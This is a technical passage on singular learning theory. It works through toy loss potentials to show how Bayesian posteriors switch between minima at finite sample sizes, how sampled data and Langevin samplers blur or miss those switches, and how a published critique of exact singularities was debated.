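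Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, rely on a broader version of this fact. They place the codes of Turing machines, simple idealised computers, in a continuous space of noisy codes and ask which machine the posterior favours, given examples of inputs and outputs. To study λ, they replace the excess loss with a polynomial whose ratio to it stays between two positive constants, as the exact two-parameter algorithm does. But this criterion also allows u² + v² to be replaced by 0.01(u² + v²). Against crossing lines with the same minimum loss, u² + v² never leads, while 0.01(u² + v²) leads up to n ≈ 475.

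Murfet and Troiani warn that terms of order n, log n, log log n and 1 can all compete in the free energy, and they expect some of the lower-order terms to matter particularly for inferring programs. They call the emphasis on λ a starting point, "not the complete story". They also note that a machine which gets some answers wrong can dominate a correct one at small to moderate n if it fits well on average and has a small λ. The raised crossing lines are a two-parameter example of this. The raised bowl suggests that a wrong machine could lead even with the larger λ, if a wide enough range of noisy codes around it fits nearly as well.

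Experiments that use the bare rule are subject to the same uncertainties. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Of these, 168 "grokked", meaning that they fitted the training examples first and only later, abruptly, learned to answer new ones. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy, which the paper approximates by nL + λ log n. The fitted line sloped downward as expected but explained little of the variation.

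With about 1,100 training examples, log log n is 1.95. If the change in m differed by one between two runs, the approximation would miss as much free energy as a difference of 0.28 in λ contributes. Omitted terms would add scatter if they varied between runs, but would not affect the slope if they were the same in every run. Errors in the sampling estimates of λ would also add scatter, so we cannot tell from the poor fit whether the omitted terms, the sampling errors or a wrong hypothesis is responsible.

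## Minima that merge or are only nearly degenerate

Every minimum so far has been either quadratic or exactly degenerate. A model family can pass smoothly from one to the other. Take a normal model with variance ½ and mean w², and let the true mean be τ. Up to a constant, the loss is

L(w) = (w² − τ)².

If τ = 0, this is the quartic minimum w⁴. If τ is negative, the model cannot reach the true mean, and expanding the square gives w⁴ + εw² plus a constant, with ε = −2τ. This minimum is quadratic, but its curvature is small when τ is near zero. If τ is positive, write τ = h², and there are two quadratic minima at w = ±h. The learning coefficient λ is ½ for every τ except zero, where it is ¼. At finite n, the posterior changes continuously with τ, and both integrals have closed forms that describe this change.

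### A quartic minimum with a small quadratic term

For w⁴ + εw², the substitution s = n^(1/4) w turns the exponent into −s⁴ − ε√n s². The shape of the posterior therefore depends on ε and n only through ε√n. The evidence, with the constant prior density left out, is

Z = ½√ε e^z K_{1/4}(z), with z = nε²/8.

K_{1/4} is a modified Bessel function, which behaves like z^(−1/4) near zero and like e^(−z)/√z for large z. When z is small, Z is close to 1.813 n^(−1/4), the result for w⁴ alone. When z is large, Z approaches √(π/(nε)), the result for εw² alone.

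The slope of −log Z against log n serves as an effective λ at each sample size. As with the crossing lines, it equals n times the average excess loss under the posterior. Here it is

¼ + z (K_{3/4}(z)/K_{1/4}(z) − 1).

The table takes ε = 0.01 and sets this minimum against a separate parabola w² with the same loss and prior density.

| n | Effective λ | Odds of w⁴ + 0.01w² against w² | Odds of w⁴ against w² |
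|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| 80,000 | 0.45 | 9.3 | 17.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 9.9 | 32.3 |

The posterior odds of the nearly quartic minimum against the parabolic one level off at 1/√ε, or 10, which gives it 91% of the posterior. If it were exactly quartic, the odds would keep growing without limit.

The effective λ is halfway from ¼ to ½ near n = 12,000 and about four fifths of the way at n = 80,000, where z reaches 1. It starts to drift early because its first correction is proportional to ε√n, which is already noticeable when nε² is still small.

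When the nearly quartic minimum is raised by ΔL = 0.001 and the parabola stays at loss 0, the rule "minimise nL + λ log n" selects the parabola at every n, because both minima have λ = ½. The exact integrals, however, give the nearly quartic minimum the larger share of the posterior until n is about 1,760. Treating it as an exact w⁴ puts the switch at 1,911, which is 9% too late. Treating it as the parabola 0.01w², which has the correct λ and curvature, puts the switch at 2,303, which is 31% too late. The quartic approximation is more accurate here, despite its wrong λ, because the switch happens well below n = 1/ε² = 10,000.

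When the loss gap is one millionth, the ranking reverses. The exact switch occurs at about 2.30 million data points. The parabola formula also gives 2.30 million, while the quartic formula gives 3.81 million.

### Two wells too close to separate

For positive τ the evidence of the double well (w² − h²)² is

Z = (πh/2) e^(−z) [I_{1/4}(z) + I_{−1/4}(z)], with z = nh⁴/2,

where I is the other kind of modified Bessel function, which grows roughly as e^z. By symmetry, each well holds half of the posterior at every n. What changes is whether the two halves are separate peaks. The loss at the top of the barrier, w = 0, is h⁴, so the posterior density there is exp(−nh⁴) times the density at the bottom of either well. The barrier matters only once n is of order h^(−4), which is 10,000 for h = 0.1.

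| n | Density at w = 0 relative to w = ±0.1 | Effective λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.42 |
| 34,000 | 3% | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.50 |

At n = 1,000 the posterior is one broad hump with a shallow dent in the middle, so assigning half of its mass to each "minimum" would be arithmetically correct but not useful.

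On its way from ¼ to ½, the effective λ first falls to about 0.21, because the potential between the wells is flatter than the bottom of w⁴. It later overshoots to 0.58, because the posterior loses mass between the wells while also narrowing inside each one, so the evidence drops faster than it would from narrowing alone. No point of this potential has λ = 0.21 or 0.58 at any h. An estimate of λ taken from the posterior at a single sample size can therefore lie outside the range of the true values nearby.

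### Two unlike minima that merge

Liam Carroll's example of merging starts from the potential with one quadratic and one quartic minimum, (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, and moves them towards each other:

L(w) = (w + 1 − θ)²(w − 1 + θ)⁴.

As θ increases from 0 to 1, the quadratic minimum at −(1 − θ) and the quartic minimum at 1 − θ approach the origin. They merge at θ = 1, where the loss is w⁶ and λ falls to 1/6, lower than its value at either separate minimum.

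With h = 1 − θ and w = hu, the loss becomes h⁶(u+1)²(u−1)⁴. Apart from the effect of the ends of the interval, the posterior shares with n data points are therefore the same as those for the original potential with nh⁶ data points. In the original potential, the quartic minimum has 90% of the posterior at n = 100. The same share requires 6,400 data points at h = ½ and 100 million at h = 0.1.

The barrier between the two minima is 1.40h⁶ high. For h = 0.1, n times this height reaches one nat only when n is about 700,000, compared with 10,000 for the double well with the same h. At smaller n the posterior is close to that of w⁶, and it is not useful to ask which minimum dominates. The large-n formula for the odds, 2.89 (nh⁶)^(1/4), favours the quadratic minimum when nh⁶ is below about 0.014, but the posterior then has no separate peaks to compare.

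### First-order and second-order transitions

Physicists classify phase transitions by which derivative of the free energy jumps. The first derivative jumps at a first-order transition, such as boiling, while at a second-order transition the first derivative is continuous and the second jumps. Researchers in singular learning theory borrow these terms, usually calling an exchange between separate minima first-order and a merging or splitting of minima second-order.

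The potentials show where the two definitions agree. As n goes to infinity, the free energy per data point, F/n, tends to the lowest loss. For two separate wells with losses 0 and g, the lowest loss is the smaller of 0 and g. Its slope jumps from 1 to 0 as g increases through zero, so the transition is first-order. For (w² − τ)², the lowest loss is τ² when τ is negative and 0 otherwise. Its slope is continuous at τ = 0, but its second derivative jumps from 2 to 0.

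Carroll's example is second-order only in the looser sense that minima merge. Its lowest loss is zero for every θ, so the limit of F/n has no jump in any derivative. At θ = 1, the change is in λ, the coefficient of log n. Carroll's page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a 2021 master's thesis that found transitions of both kinds in the posterior of small neural networks when the true distribution was varied. Moving τ also varies the true distribution.

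At finite n neither kind of jump exists. The evidence is an integral of a positive function that depends smoothly on τ, g and n, so F has derivatives of every order. The classification survives as a difference in how fast the rounding disappears:

- In the first-order case, the derivative of F/n with respect to g is the posterior share of the second well. At n = 10,000 and with wells of the same shape, this share falls from 95% to 5% while g rises by 0.0006. That width shrinks as 1/n.
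- In the second-order case, the second derivative of F/n with respect to τ is 1.81 at τ = −0.01, 1.46 at τ = 0 and 0.44 at τ = 0.01, again for n = 10,000. That width shrinks only as 1/√n.

A switch that happens as n increases fits the definitions less well, because a true jump can occur only in the limit of infinite n. With a fixed loss gap, the switch comes at some finite n_cr and is smooth there. It sharpens slowly as the gap shrinks and n_cr grows. For the quartic well raised by 0.001, n had to grow by a factor of 3.6 from the switch before that well's share of the posterior fell to 1%. With a gap of 0.00001, the factor is still 2.5. "First-order" is a fair description of the switch because the posterior moves between distinct peaks, but the term should not be taken to mean that the switch is sudden.

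### The objection to exact singularities

In singular learning theory (SLT), λ is a property of an exactly degenerate minimum of the infinite-data loss. The LessWrong post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that this description is wrong for the models people train. The post agrees that free energy governs Bayesian generalisation and that the usual sampling estimates of λ measure something real, but disputes that they mainly measure the geometry of a singularity.

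Part of the argument is that degeneracy is unstable, since an arbitrarily small change to a loss can make a degenerate minimum quadratic. An earlier note by the same writer, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, concludes that if the true loss differs even slightly from the idealised one, it has the limit of an ordinary quadratic minimum, apart from small corrections for symmetries of the architecture.

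The post exempts very small models, of perhaps 20 parameters, so one-parameter potentials cannot refute it. They can test its reasoning about instability, and w⁴ + εw² is the simplest case. The reasoning is correct in the limit of infinite data. λ is ½ for every positive ε, but at ε = 0.01 this value is almost useless for describing the posterior with fewer than several thousand data points.

A singular potential can be the right approximation at every n used in practice, even when the true loss is not singular. The potential w⁴ is the wrong loss here, but it predicts the posterior well while n is far below 1/ε², and it gave a more accurate location for the switch at ΔL = 0.001 than the true λ and curvature did. The error would also be hard to detect from the data. With ε = 0.01, the true mean is −0.005, and the average of 10,000 data points has a standard deviation of 0.007, too large to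 distinguish that mean from zero.

These results bear on the earlier note's question of the problems and scales at which a singular approximation to the loss describes Bayesian learning. For the one-parameter loss w⁴ + εw², it does so when n is well below 1/ε². For the double well, up to n = h^(−4), the quartic approximation gets the size of the evidence roughly right, but the effective λ falls from ¼ to about 0.21 and then rises to 0.42, so a single measured value would not reliably identify the singularity.

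The reply is weaker when there are more parameters. Suppose the loss is a sum of ten terms wᵢ⁴ + εᵢwᵢ², with εᵢ falling by factors of ten from 0.1 to 10^(−10). Effective λs add, so the total starts near 2.5 and ends at 5. Each term changes at an n a hundred times larger than the previous one, so the total rises by about ⅛ for every tenfold increase in n across the range where these changes occur. The total never stays constant over a long range of n, so no single singular model is the right one to choose. The earlier note describes a similar case, in which a matrix is factorised into two smaller ones and its singular values (which measure its strength in different directions) decline as a power law. No gap separates the values small enough to treat as zero from the rest, and the note reports that the singular prediction then gets even the growth of the free energy wrong.

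In the post's main example, the limit can be out of reach even though the degeneracy is exact. A network with one input, 128 hidden units and one output computes a sum of terms aᵢ tanh(bᵢx), and the true function is zero. The post splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials, a standard set of independent components. The loss is the sum of their squared coefficients, which shrink very quickly as the degree rises. With n data points, a component whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n has no effect on the posterior. More components therefore begin to affect the posterior only gradually as n grows, and a heuristic count suggests that the effective λ grows as the square of log n. A sampling experiment was consistent with this, though the post warns that sampling at such high precision is delicate.

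The post took the true λ to be 64 and concluded that no realistic data set could reach it. That number is wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on the theory, raised the problem in the comments, and the post's author accepted the correction. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact value for a network with H hidden units, one input and one output:

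λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2), where r is √H rounded down.

For H = 128, r is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. The value λ = 64 is for a different network, in which the bᵢ stay fixed at random values and only the aᵢ are learned. That network is regular and has 128 parameters, so its λ is 128/2.

The correction greatly reduces the amount of data needed. If the effective λ grows as the square of log n, reaching 5.65 takes about 0.3 times the log n needed to reach 64, so a requirement of 10⁴⁰ data points would drop to about 10¹². That is still a very large data set for learning that a function of one variable is zero, and the post's author maintained that the basic problem remained.

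Gerraty also disputed how far the example generalises. The claim that the data requirement grows exponentially with network size assumes that λ grows with the width. For a two-layer linear network, and for some networks built from the function max(0, x), λ does not depend on the width once the network is wide enough, so the data requirement may not depend on it either. The author agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks. Another commenter pointed to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), which studies how the modes of the data distribution, roughly its main patterns, affect estimates of λ. The author liked the work but said it does not address the objection, because it simplifies the training signal and still explains the result by geometry.

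Watanabe's paper argues the opposite, that singularities matter even in wide networks. It compares learning both layers with learning only the output layer. When n is much larger than H, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, which is 5.65/n when both layers are learned and 64/n when only the output layer is. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the figures are at most about 13,700/n and about 500,000/n, respectively. The expected excess loss is lower when more parameters are learned, which a theory that counts parameters cannot explain.

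However, these are leading terms for large n, and the objection is about how large n must be before they hold. One step in Watanabe's derivation supports the post on this point. In the network with fixed bᵢ, each independent direction of the output weights has an eigenvalue ν, the average squared effect of a unit change on the output. The direction counts as nν/(nν + 1) of a parameter, so it hardly counts if ν is far below 1/n. The 128 curves tanh(bᵢx) are so alike that most of the eigenvalues must be tiny, so the regular network too will stay far below 64/n at ordinary sample sizes. The ratio between 64 and 5.65 applies in the limit of large n, and the advantage at a realistic n could be much smaller.

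Watanabe adds that when both layers learn, the posterior may jump from one singularity to another as the amount of data grows, while a network with fixed bᵢ has no such transitions. The argument is qualitative, and the paper does not calculate where any switch would occur.

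## How sampled data blur the switch

Even with the averaged loss, the minima's posterior shares change gradually around n_cr, where each is 50%. Sampled data blur the switch in a second way, because two data sets of the same size can favour different minima.

### The width of the averaged switch

If the higher-loss minimum has log-odds x, its posterior share is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function. The share is 90% when x is log 9, or 2.20, and 10% when x is −2.20. To go from one to the other, the log-odds

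−nΔL + Δλ log n + c

must fall by 4.39 nats. Near n_cr, each additional data point lowers them by ΔL − Δλ/n_cr. Treating that slope as constant and dividing the resulting range of n by n_cr gives

relative width ≈ 4.39 / (n_cr ΔL − Δλ).

The denominator also equals Δλ(log n_cr − 1) + c by the crossing equation, so the switch is sharp only if Δλ or c is large. But λ is at most ½ with one parameter and at most 1 with two, so Δλ is small in all the potentials so far. For the quartic and quadratic wells, with Δλ = ¼ and c close to zero, the relative width falls to 1 only when n_cr reaches about 100 million.

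| Higher-loss minimum | n_cr | Width formula | Actual range from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic well, raised by 0.001 | 1,911 | 2.6 | Share never reaches 90% |
| Quartic well, raised by 0.00001 | 319,000 | 1.5 | 56,000 to 553,000, or 1.6 n_cr |
| Crossing lines against a bowl, raised by 0.01 | 458 | 1.1 | 179 to 705, or 1.1 n_cr |
| Quadratic well with a 20 times denser prior, raised by 0.001 | 2,996 | 1.5 | 799 to 5,193, or 1.5 n_cr |

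If the result is above 1, the approximation may have failed, because it assumes a constant slope from less than half of n_cr to more than one and a half times n_cr, and the slope changes a good deal over that range when Δλ is positive. If the result is above 2, as in the first row, the formula puts the 90% point at a negative sample size. The approximation is close to the actual range in the next two rows, and it is exact in the last because Δλ is zero. The exact ends of the range can be found by solving the crossing equation twice, once with c lowered by log 9 and once with c raised by log 9.

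### Different data sets, different switches

For the second kind of blur, take observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and true mean 0. The lower-loss minimum predicts the true mean and its rival predicts a mean of μ. A single observation x then adds

μ²/2 − μx

to the log-likelihood difference in favour of the true mean. The average of this is the loss gap, ΔL = μ²/2, and its standard deviation is μ, or √(2ΔL). Over n independent observations, the difference has mean nΔL and standard deviation √(2nΔL). This calculation fixes the prediction at each minimum and ignores fluctuations inside each well.

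The factor of 2 also appears outside this example. *This tutorial demonstrates how to use the R package wevid* credits Turing with the general result that if the log-likelihood ratio between a true and a false hypothesis is normally distributed, its variance is twice its mean.

For ΔL = 0.001, the rival predicts a mean of 0.045. At n = 1,911, where the averaged shares are equal, the loss penalty on the quartic well has mean 1.91 and standard deviation 1.95. Because the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, the switch happens at very different n in different data sets.

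| n | Quartic share, averaged loss | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Data sets in which the quartic well leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 76% | 0.71 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 1.41 | 70% |
| 1,911 | 50% | 1.95 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 27% | 2.45 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 3.16 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4.47 | 4% |

With 10,000 observations, the quartic well's share of the posterior is 0.05% when computed from the averaged loss. But the quartic well still has the largest share in about one data set in 23. Its share averaged over data sets is about 5%, a hundred times the figure from the averaged loss.

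As a single data set grows, the posterior can switch between the minima several times. The log-odds follow a random walk with a slight downward drift, and near n = 1,911 the random part outweighs the drift over stretches of up to about 2,600 observations. The largest swings that keep recurring in such a walk have size σ√(2n log log n), where σ is the standard deviation of one step, according to notes from Duke University. This grows more slowly than nΔL, so the posterior eventually favors the lower-loss minimum permanently.

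The fluctuations inside the wells can be calculated for the two-coordinate normal model that produced the quadratic and quartic wells. Its second coordinate carries the loss gap and has exactly the noise described above. The mean of the first coordinate is w in the quadratic well, which can match any sample average, but w² in the quartic well, which cannot match a negative one. Integrating over w shows that this difference shifts the quartic well's log-odds by −0.34 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.76, at any n large enough for the ends of the intervals not to matter. At n = 1,911, the total standard deviation rises only from 1.95 to 2.10. The average shift matters more because it moves the n at which the mean log-odds are zero from 1,911 to about 1,510.

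Ignoring the fluctuations inside the wells again, the spread of n_cr between data sets, as a fraction of n_cr, is roughly

√(2n_cr ΔL) / (n_cr ΔL − Δλ).

For the quartic well raised by 0.001, this estimate is 1.2, which is so large that it is only a rough guide. As the loss gap shrinks, n_cr ΔL grows like log n_cr. The logistic width shrinks as 1/(n_cr ΔL), but the spread between data sets shrinks only as 1/√(n_cr ΔL), so data noise becomes the larger source of blur. With Δλ = ¼ and no constant, a spread of 10% would require n_cr of about e⁸⁰⁰.

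If two minima have the same expected loss but predict different distributions, sampling noise determines which one the posterior favors. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* gives an example in which a single logistic unit, σ(ax + b), is fitted to a curve that rises, stays flat and falls again. The unit can follow the rise or the fall but not both, so two parameters, (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), are equally good. Their total losses on a sample of size n differ by a random amount that grows as √n, and the posterior concentrates on the parameter with the lower loss.

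The difference in λ hardly matters when tied minima predict different distributions. Suppose the true mean is 0 and two minima predict means of 0.1 and −0.1. At n = 10,000, the log-likelihood difference between them has a standard deviation of 20 nats. If one minimum is w⁴ and the other w², the smaller λ adds only 2.3 nats to the quartic minimum's log posterior weight. The quartic minimum therefore leads in only 55% of data sets, and this share falls towards 50% as n grows. The rule that the minimum with the smaller λ wins a tie holds for averaged potentials and for minima that give the same distribution, like those of (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, but not in this case.

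The same random difference lowers the average free energy, because the posterior can concentrate on whichever minimum the sample favours. For two minima, the reduction is √(nV/2π), where V is the variance of the log-likelihood difference per observation. In the example with means of ±0.1, the reduction is 8 nats at n = 10,000.

### The 5-gon and the 6-gon

Chen and colleagues study the Toy Model of Superposition, a small autoencoder that passes six inputs through two hidden units and has a two-dimensional weight vector for each input. In the 5-gon arrangement, five of these vectors form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input, while in the 6-gon all six form a hexagon.

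The earlier values for this switch (ΔL = 0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and c = 2.75) give n_cr = 601, so the relative width is 4.39/(12.35 − 1.5), or about 40% of n_cr. In the exact solution, the 5-gon's share falls from 90% at n = 477 to 10% at n = 721. This switch is much sharper than any in the table of widths, mainly because its Δλ is larger.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues generated ten data sets at each sample size and ran six sampling chains on each, which left 3,000 posterior samples per data set. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the polygon around its weight vectors and the number of positive biases. The average proportions showed a switch between n = 600 and n = 700, which they confirmed by inspecting clusters of samples at n = 500 and n = 700.

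Their caveats limit what the agreement can show:

- The 5-gon's part of the constant is only a lower bound, because the bias on the ignored input can be any negative number, and a larger one would bring the predicted switch forward.
- Below n = 400 the classifier is less reliable, because the posterior spreads out, other arrangements with higher loss appear, and many samples lie far from any known minimum.
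- At much larger n the sampler fails. At n = 4,000 most chains started near a variant of the 5-gon and rarely left it, so the proportions mainly reflected where the chains began.

The squared error in the paper's loss also differs by a factor of two from that in its probability model. The model's density is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f‖²), where f is the network's output, but the loss is the average of ‖x − f‖². Including the ½ halves the loss gap, and the crossing equation then gives n ≈ 1,320 instead of 601. The original comparison holds if the code left out the ½, but if the sampler used the density as printed, a switch near n = 650 would require a further constant of nearly 6 nats against the 5-gon.

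Data noise complicates the comparison further. Each data point activates one randomly chosen input with a strength between 0 and 1. With the published weights and the loss as Chen and colleagues compute it, the log-likelihood difference between the 6-gon and a 5-gon that ignores one particular input has a standard deviation of 0.17 nats per data point, or 4.2 nats when summed over n = 601 data points.

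But the input that the 5-gon ignores can also depend on the data. The six versions of the 5-gon have equal average loss but make different predictions, like the two fits of the logistic unit, so the posterior favours the version whose ignored input happens to be rare or weak in the data set. A rough calculation puts the average benefit to the 5-gon at 4 nats near n = 600, which alone would delay the predicted switch to nearly n = 900. The switch point would still vary between data sets by about 140 data points, or by about 45 if averaged over ten data sets.

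The experiment is good evidence that the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at several hundred data points. The match to 601 is much weaker evidence for the formula, because each omitted effect is larger than the disagreement between the formula and the experiment.

### A peak in the variance

Watanabe notes that jumps between neighbourhoods make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong. The variance of nL under the posterior is one possible sign of a switch. Inside a single well, for large n, nL exceeds its minimum by λ on average, and its variance is also λ. LaMont and Wiggins call this variance the learning capacity. For a mixture of two exponential decays with 100 observations, they find a learning capacity of 0.61 at a singular point, where one component has zero weight, and 1.5, half the number of parameters, far from that point.

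Now let the posterior divide between two wells, with share p in the higher-loss one. The variance of nL becomes

p λ_high + (1 − p) λ_low + p(1 − p)(nΔL − Δλ)².

The first two terms average the variances within the wells. The last term arises because the mean of nL differs between the wells by nΔL − Δλ. At n_cr, this difference is the denominator of the width formula, so the last term is about 4.8 divided by the square of the relative width. A narrower switch therefore produces a higher peak.

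For the quartic well raised by 0.001, the variance is 0.32 at n = 100 and 1.07 at the switch. It peaks at 2.10 near n = 3,650 and then falls towards ½. The peak is at almost twice n_cr because the gap nΔL keeps growing after the wells have equal shares of the posterior. At the peak, the quartic well has only 17% of the posterior. With the published values for the 5-gon and 6-gon, the formula gives a much clearer peak of about 39 near n = 625, compared with 7 for the 5-gon alone and 8.5 for the 6-gon alone.

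Physical systems with two energy levels show the same kind of peak. Their heat capacity, which is the variance of energy divided by temperature squared, is highest at intermediate temperatures. At very low temperature only the lower level is occupied, so the energy hardly varies. At high temperature both levels are occupied, but the gap between them is small compared with the temperature, so the heat capacity is again low. For two loss minima, the energy gap is ΔL.

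Johnston, Mueller and Janke (2016), in *Plaquette Ising models, degeneracy and scaling*, use a similar two-state picture for a first-order transition in a lattice of magnetic spins. They ignore fluctuations inside each phase and obtain a heat capacity proportional to W(1 − W), where W is the fraction of time spent in the ordered phases. For a fixed energy gap, the heat capacity is largest when W is one half. The peak height is proportional to the lattice volume, so a large system has a very sharp transition. In a finite volume the jump becomes a rounded peak, as *Recent Developments in Monte Carlo Simulations of First-Order Phase Transitions* describes. For two loss minima, the height grows only as the square of n_cr ΔL, and n_cr ΔL grows like log n_cr. The switch therefore stays blurred at sample sizes where a physicist would expect a sharp transition.

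The last term in the variance can peak even when the posterior does not switch wells. If two wells have the same shape and prior density, the lower one holds more of the posterior at every n, yet the term still peaks at 0.44 when nΔL is 2.4 and the higher well has 8% of the posterior. The variance can also fail to reveal a switch. If the prior is dense enough near the quadratic minimum of (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, the posterior starts there and moves to the quartic minimum as n grows, but ΔL is zero and the last term never exceeds 1/64. Detecting that switch requires tracking a quantity that differs between the minima, such as w.

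Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, develops both kinds of measurement. Plummer keeps the data fixed and raises the likelihood to a power β, which acts as an inverse temperature. The posterior average of any quantity changes with β at a rate equal to that quantity's posterior covariance with the log-likelihood. This identity gives the slope used in the width formula when the quantity is one well's share of the posterior. When the quantity is the log-likelihood, the rate is its variance, which Plummer expects to peak when different explanations of the data compete.

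Plummer's three experiments use a symmetric mixture of normal distributions, a regression with a low-rank matrix and a network with ten hidden units. Each tracks a quantity that describes the model's structure, such as the effective number of active hidden units. β times the variance of that quantity peaks near the value of β at which the structure changes. This supports using fluctuations as a sign of reorganisation, but the plots do not show the variance of the log-likelihood, so they do not test the peak in nL directly. Plummer describes the experiments as illustrative and notes that sampling at many values of β takes a lot of computation for large models.

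Raising β has the same effect as collecting more data when the loss is averaged, because only the product βn matters, but not when the loss comes from a sample. There, raising β multiplies the loss gap and its noise by the same factor, whereas new observations increase the gap in proportion to n and the noise only as √n. In the example with ΔL = 0.001, about 16% of data sets with 1,911 observations fit the quartic well's prediction better than the true one. For those data sets the posterior favors the quartic well at every β, although more data would eventually reverse this preference.

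The variance estimate is also reliable only if the sampler moves between wells. When a chain stays in one well, as most did in the autoencoder at n = 4,000, its samples give only the variance inside that well, so no peak appears even if the posterior is evenly divided between wells.

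## Langevin dynamics and gradient descent on the same potentials

So far, we have computed the posterior shares by integrating over the whole parameter space. A learner that moves through that space step by step uses only the local slope, and its probability of being near each minimum may never match those shares. For potentials with one or two parameters, we can calculate the difference.

### Langevin dynamics and the barrier

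Langevin dynamics moves a parameter down the slope of the loss and adds random noise:

dw = −L′(w) dt + √(2/n) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The slope carries probability downhill at the rate L′p, where p is the density of w, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at the rate −p′/n. If p is proportional to exp(−nL), then p′ = −nL′p, so the two flows cancel at every point and the density stops changing. With a uniform prior and reflecting ends to the interval, that density is the posterior.

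A computer has to simulate Langevin dynamics in finite steps. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the simplest discretised version can diverge when the slope grows faster than linearly, as it does for w⁴. For this potential with step size h, ignoring noise, any step that starts beyond |w| = 1/√(2h) overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

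Convergence can be extremely slow even in continuous time. For the potential (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, the barrier between the quadratic and quartic minima is at w = −1/3, where the loss is 1024/729, or about 1.40. For large n, the mean time to cross it is about 0.36 e^(1.40n) from the quadratic side and 1.04 n^(1/4) e^(1.40n) from the quartic side.

| n | Quadratic to quartic | Quartic to quadratic |
|---|---|---|
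| 5 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 450,000 | 2.3 million |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10⁶¹ |

At n = 10, the exponential factor alone is about a million. A sampler with a step size of 0.01 would need about 45 million steps to cross once from the quadratic side, although it settles inside the quadratic well within a few dozen steps.

The ratio of the two times is 2.89 n^(1/4), which equals the posterior odds found earlier. Langevin dynamics therefore gives each minimum the right share, but only after many crossings in both directions. At n = 100, any realistic run stays at the minimum where it started, so its samples put 100% of the posterior there.

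A sampler can miss a switch for the same reason. In Carroll's raised potential, the posterior changes minima at about n = 17. The barrier is about 2.3 above the raised minimum, so the mean crossing time at the switch is more than 10¹⁷. Most of the other switches use separate wells with no path between them.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove how λ and m enter such times in any number of dimensions. For two sets of minima with equal loss and a single ordinary mountain pass of height h between them, the mean crossing time is proportional to

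n^(d/2−λ) (log n)^(m−1) e^(nh).

They assume a periodic parameter space and noise of equal strength in every direction. The process stays longer in a well with a smaller λ, because the well has more volume for the same exit. But barrier height has a much stronger effect. At n = 10,000, the process stays 29 times longer in the quartic well of (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ than in the quadratic one, and raising the barrier by 0.0003 would lengthen the stay by nearly as much.

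A sampler can estimate λ inside one well without crossing to another. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which λ is known exactly, and obtained useful local estimates in models with up to about 100 million parameters. A sampler can therefore estimate the terms of the free energy reasonably well even when it is useless for directly measuring each well's share of the posterior.

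### Gradient flow without noise

Without the noise term, w simply follows the slope, a process called gradient flow. Near a quadratic minimum aw², the distance to the minimum shrinks as e^(−2at). Near a quartic minimum bw⁴ it is

w(t) = w₀ / √(1 + 8b w₀² t),

which falls only as t^(−1/2). In (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.001 takes 0.14 time units at the quadratic minimum and about 31,000 at the quartic one.

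Gradient flow never crosses the barrier, so the minimum it reaches depends on where it starts. If starting points are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, 58% of runs end at the quartic minimum at any n, while that minimum's share of the posterior is 90% at n = 100. The percentages differ because the share of runs depends on the size of the whole basin, whereas the posterior share depends on the volume close to the bottom.

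On w₁²w₂² there is no barrier, yet gradient flow still does not do what the posterior does. The equations are

dw₁/dt = −2w₁w₂² and dw₂/dt = −2w₁²w₂.

Both w₁² and w₂² therefore fall at the rate 4w₁²w₂², so their difference stays constant. A run that starts at (0.8, 0.6) ends at (0.53, 0), since 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and √0.28 ≈ 0.53. Only runs that start exactly on a diagonal, where |w₁| = |w₂|, converge to the crossing, and their distance from it shrinks as t^(−1/2). From a uniform start on the square, 3.5% of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing, whatever the sample size. The posterior concentrates at the crossing as n grows, and at n = 10⁶ it has 42% of its mass within 0.1 of that point.

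Noise changes this. Once Langevin dynamics has settled near the w₂ axis, the noise keeps w₁² at about 1/(2nw₂²) on average, and off the axis the loss also slopes along w₂. The resulting average drift along w₂ is −1/(nw₂), which points towards the crossing and gets stronger as the process approaches it. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, uses this argument to conclude that in the limit of large n the process moves along its axis until it reaches the crossing, and then stays there. In that limit, half of the runs that start at distance r from the crossing reach it within time 0.36 r²n. This time is linear in n because there is no barrier.

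Larsson calls the example heuristic. The paper's theorem covers general analytic losses. It identifies a candidate for the limiting motion, which descends to ever more singular parts of the zero set, but does not prove that the process converges to this candidate. At finite n, the process is not permanently trapped, because much of the posterior still lies along the arms and a process with that long-run distribution must keep escaping.

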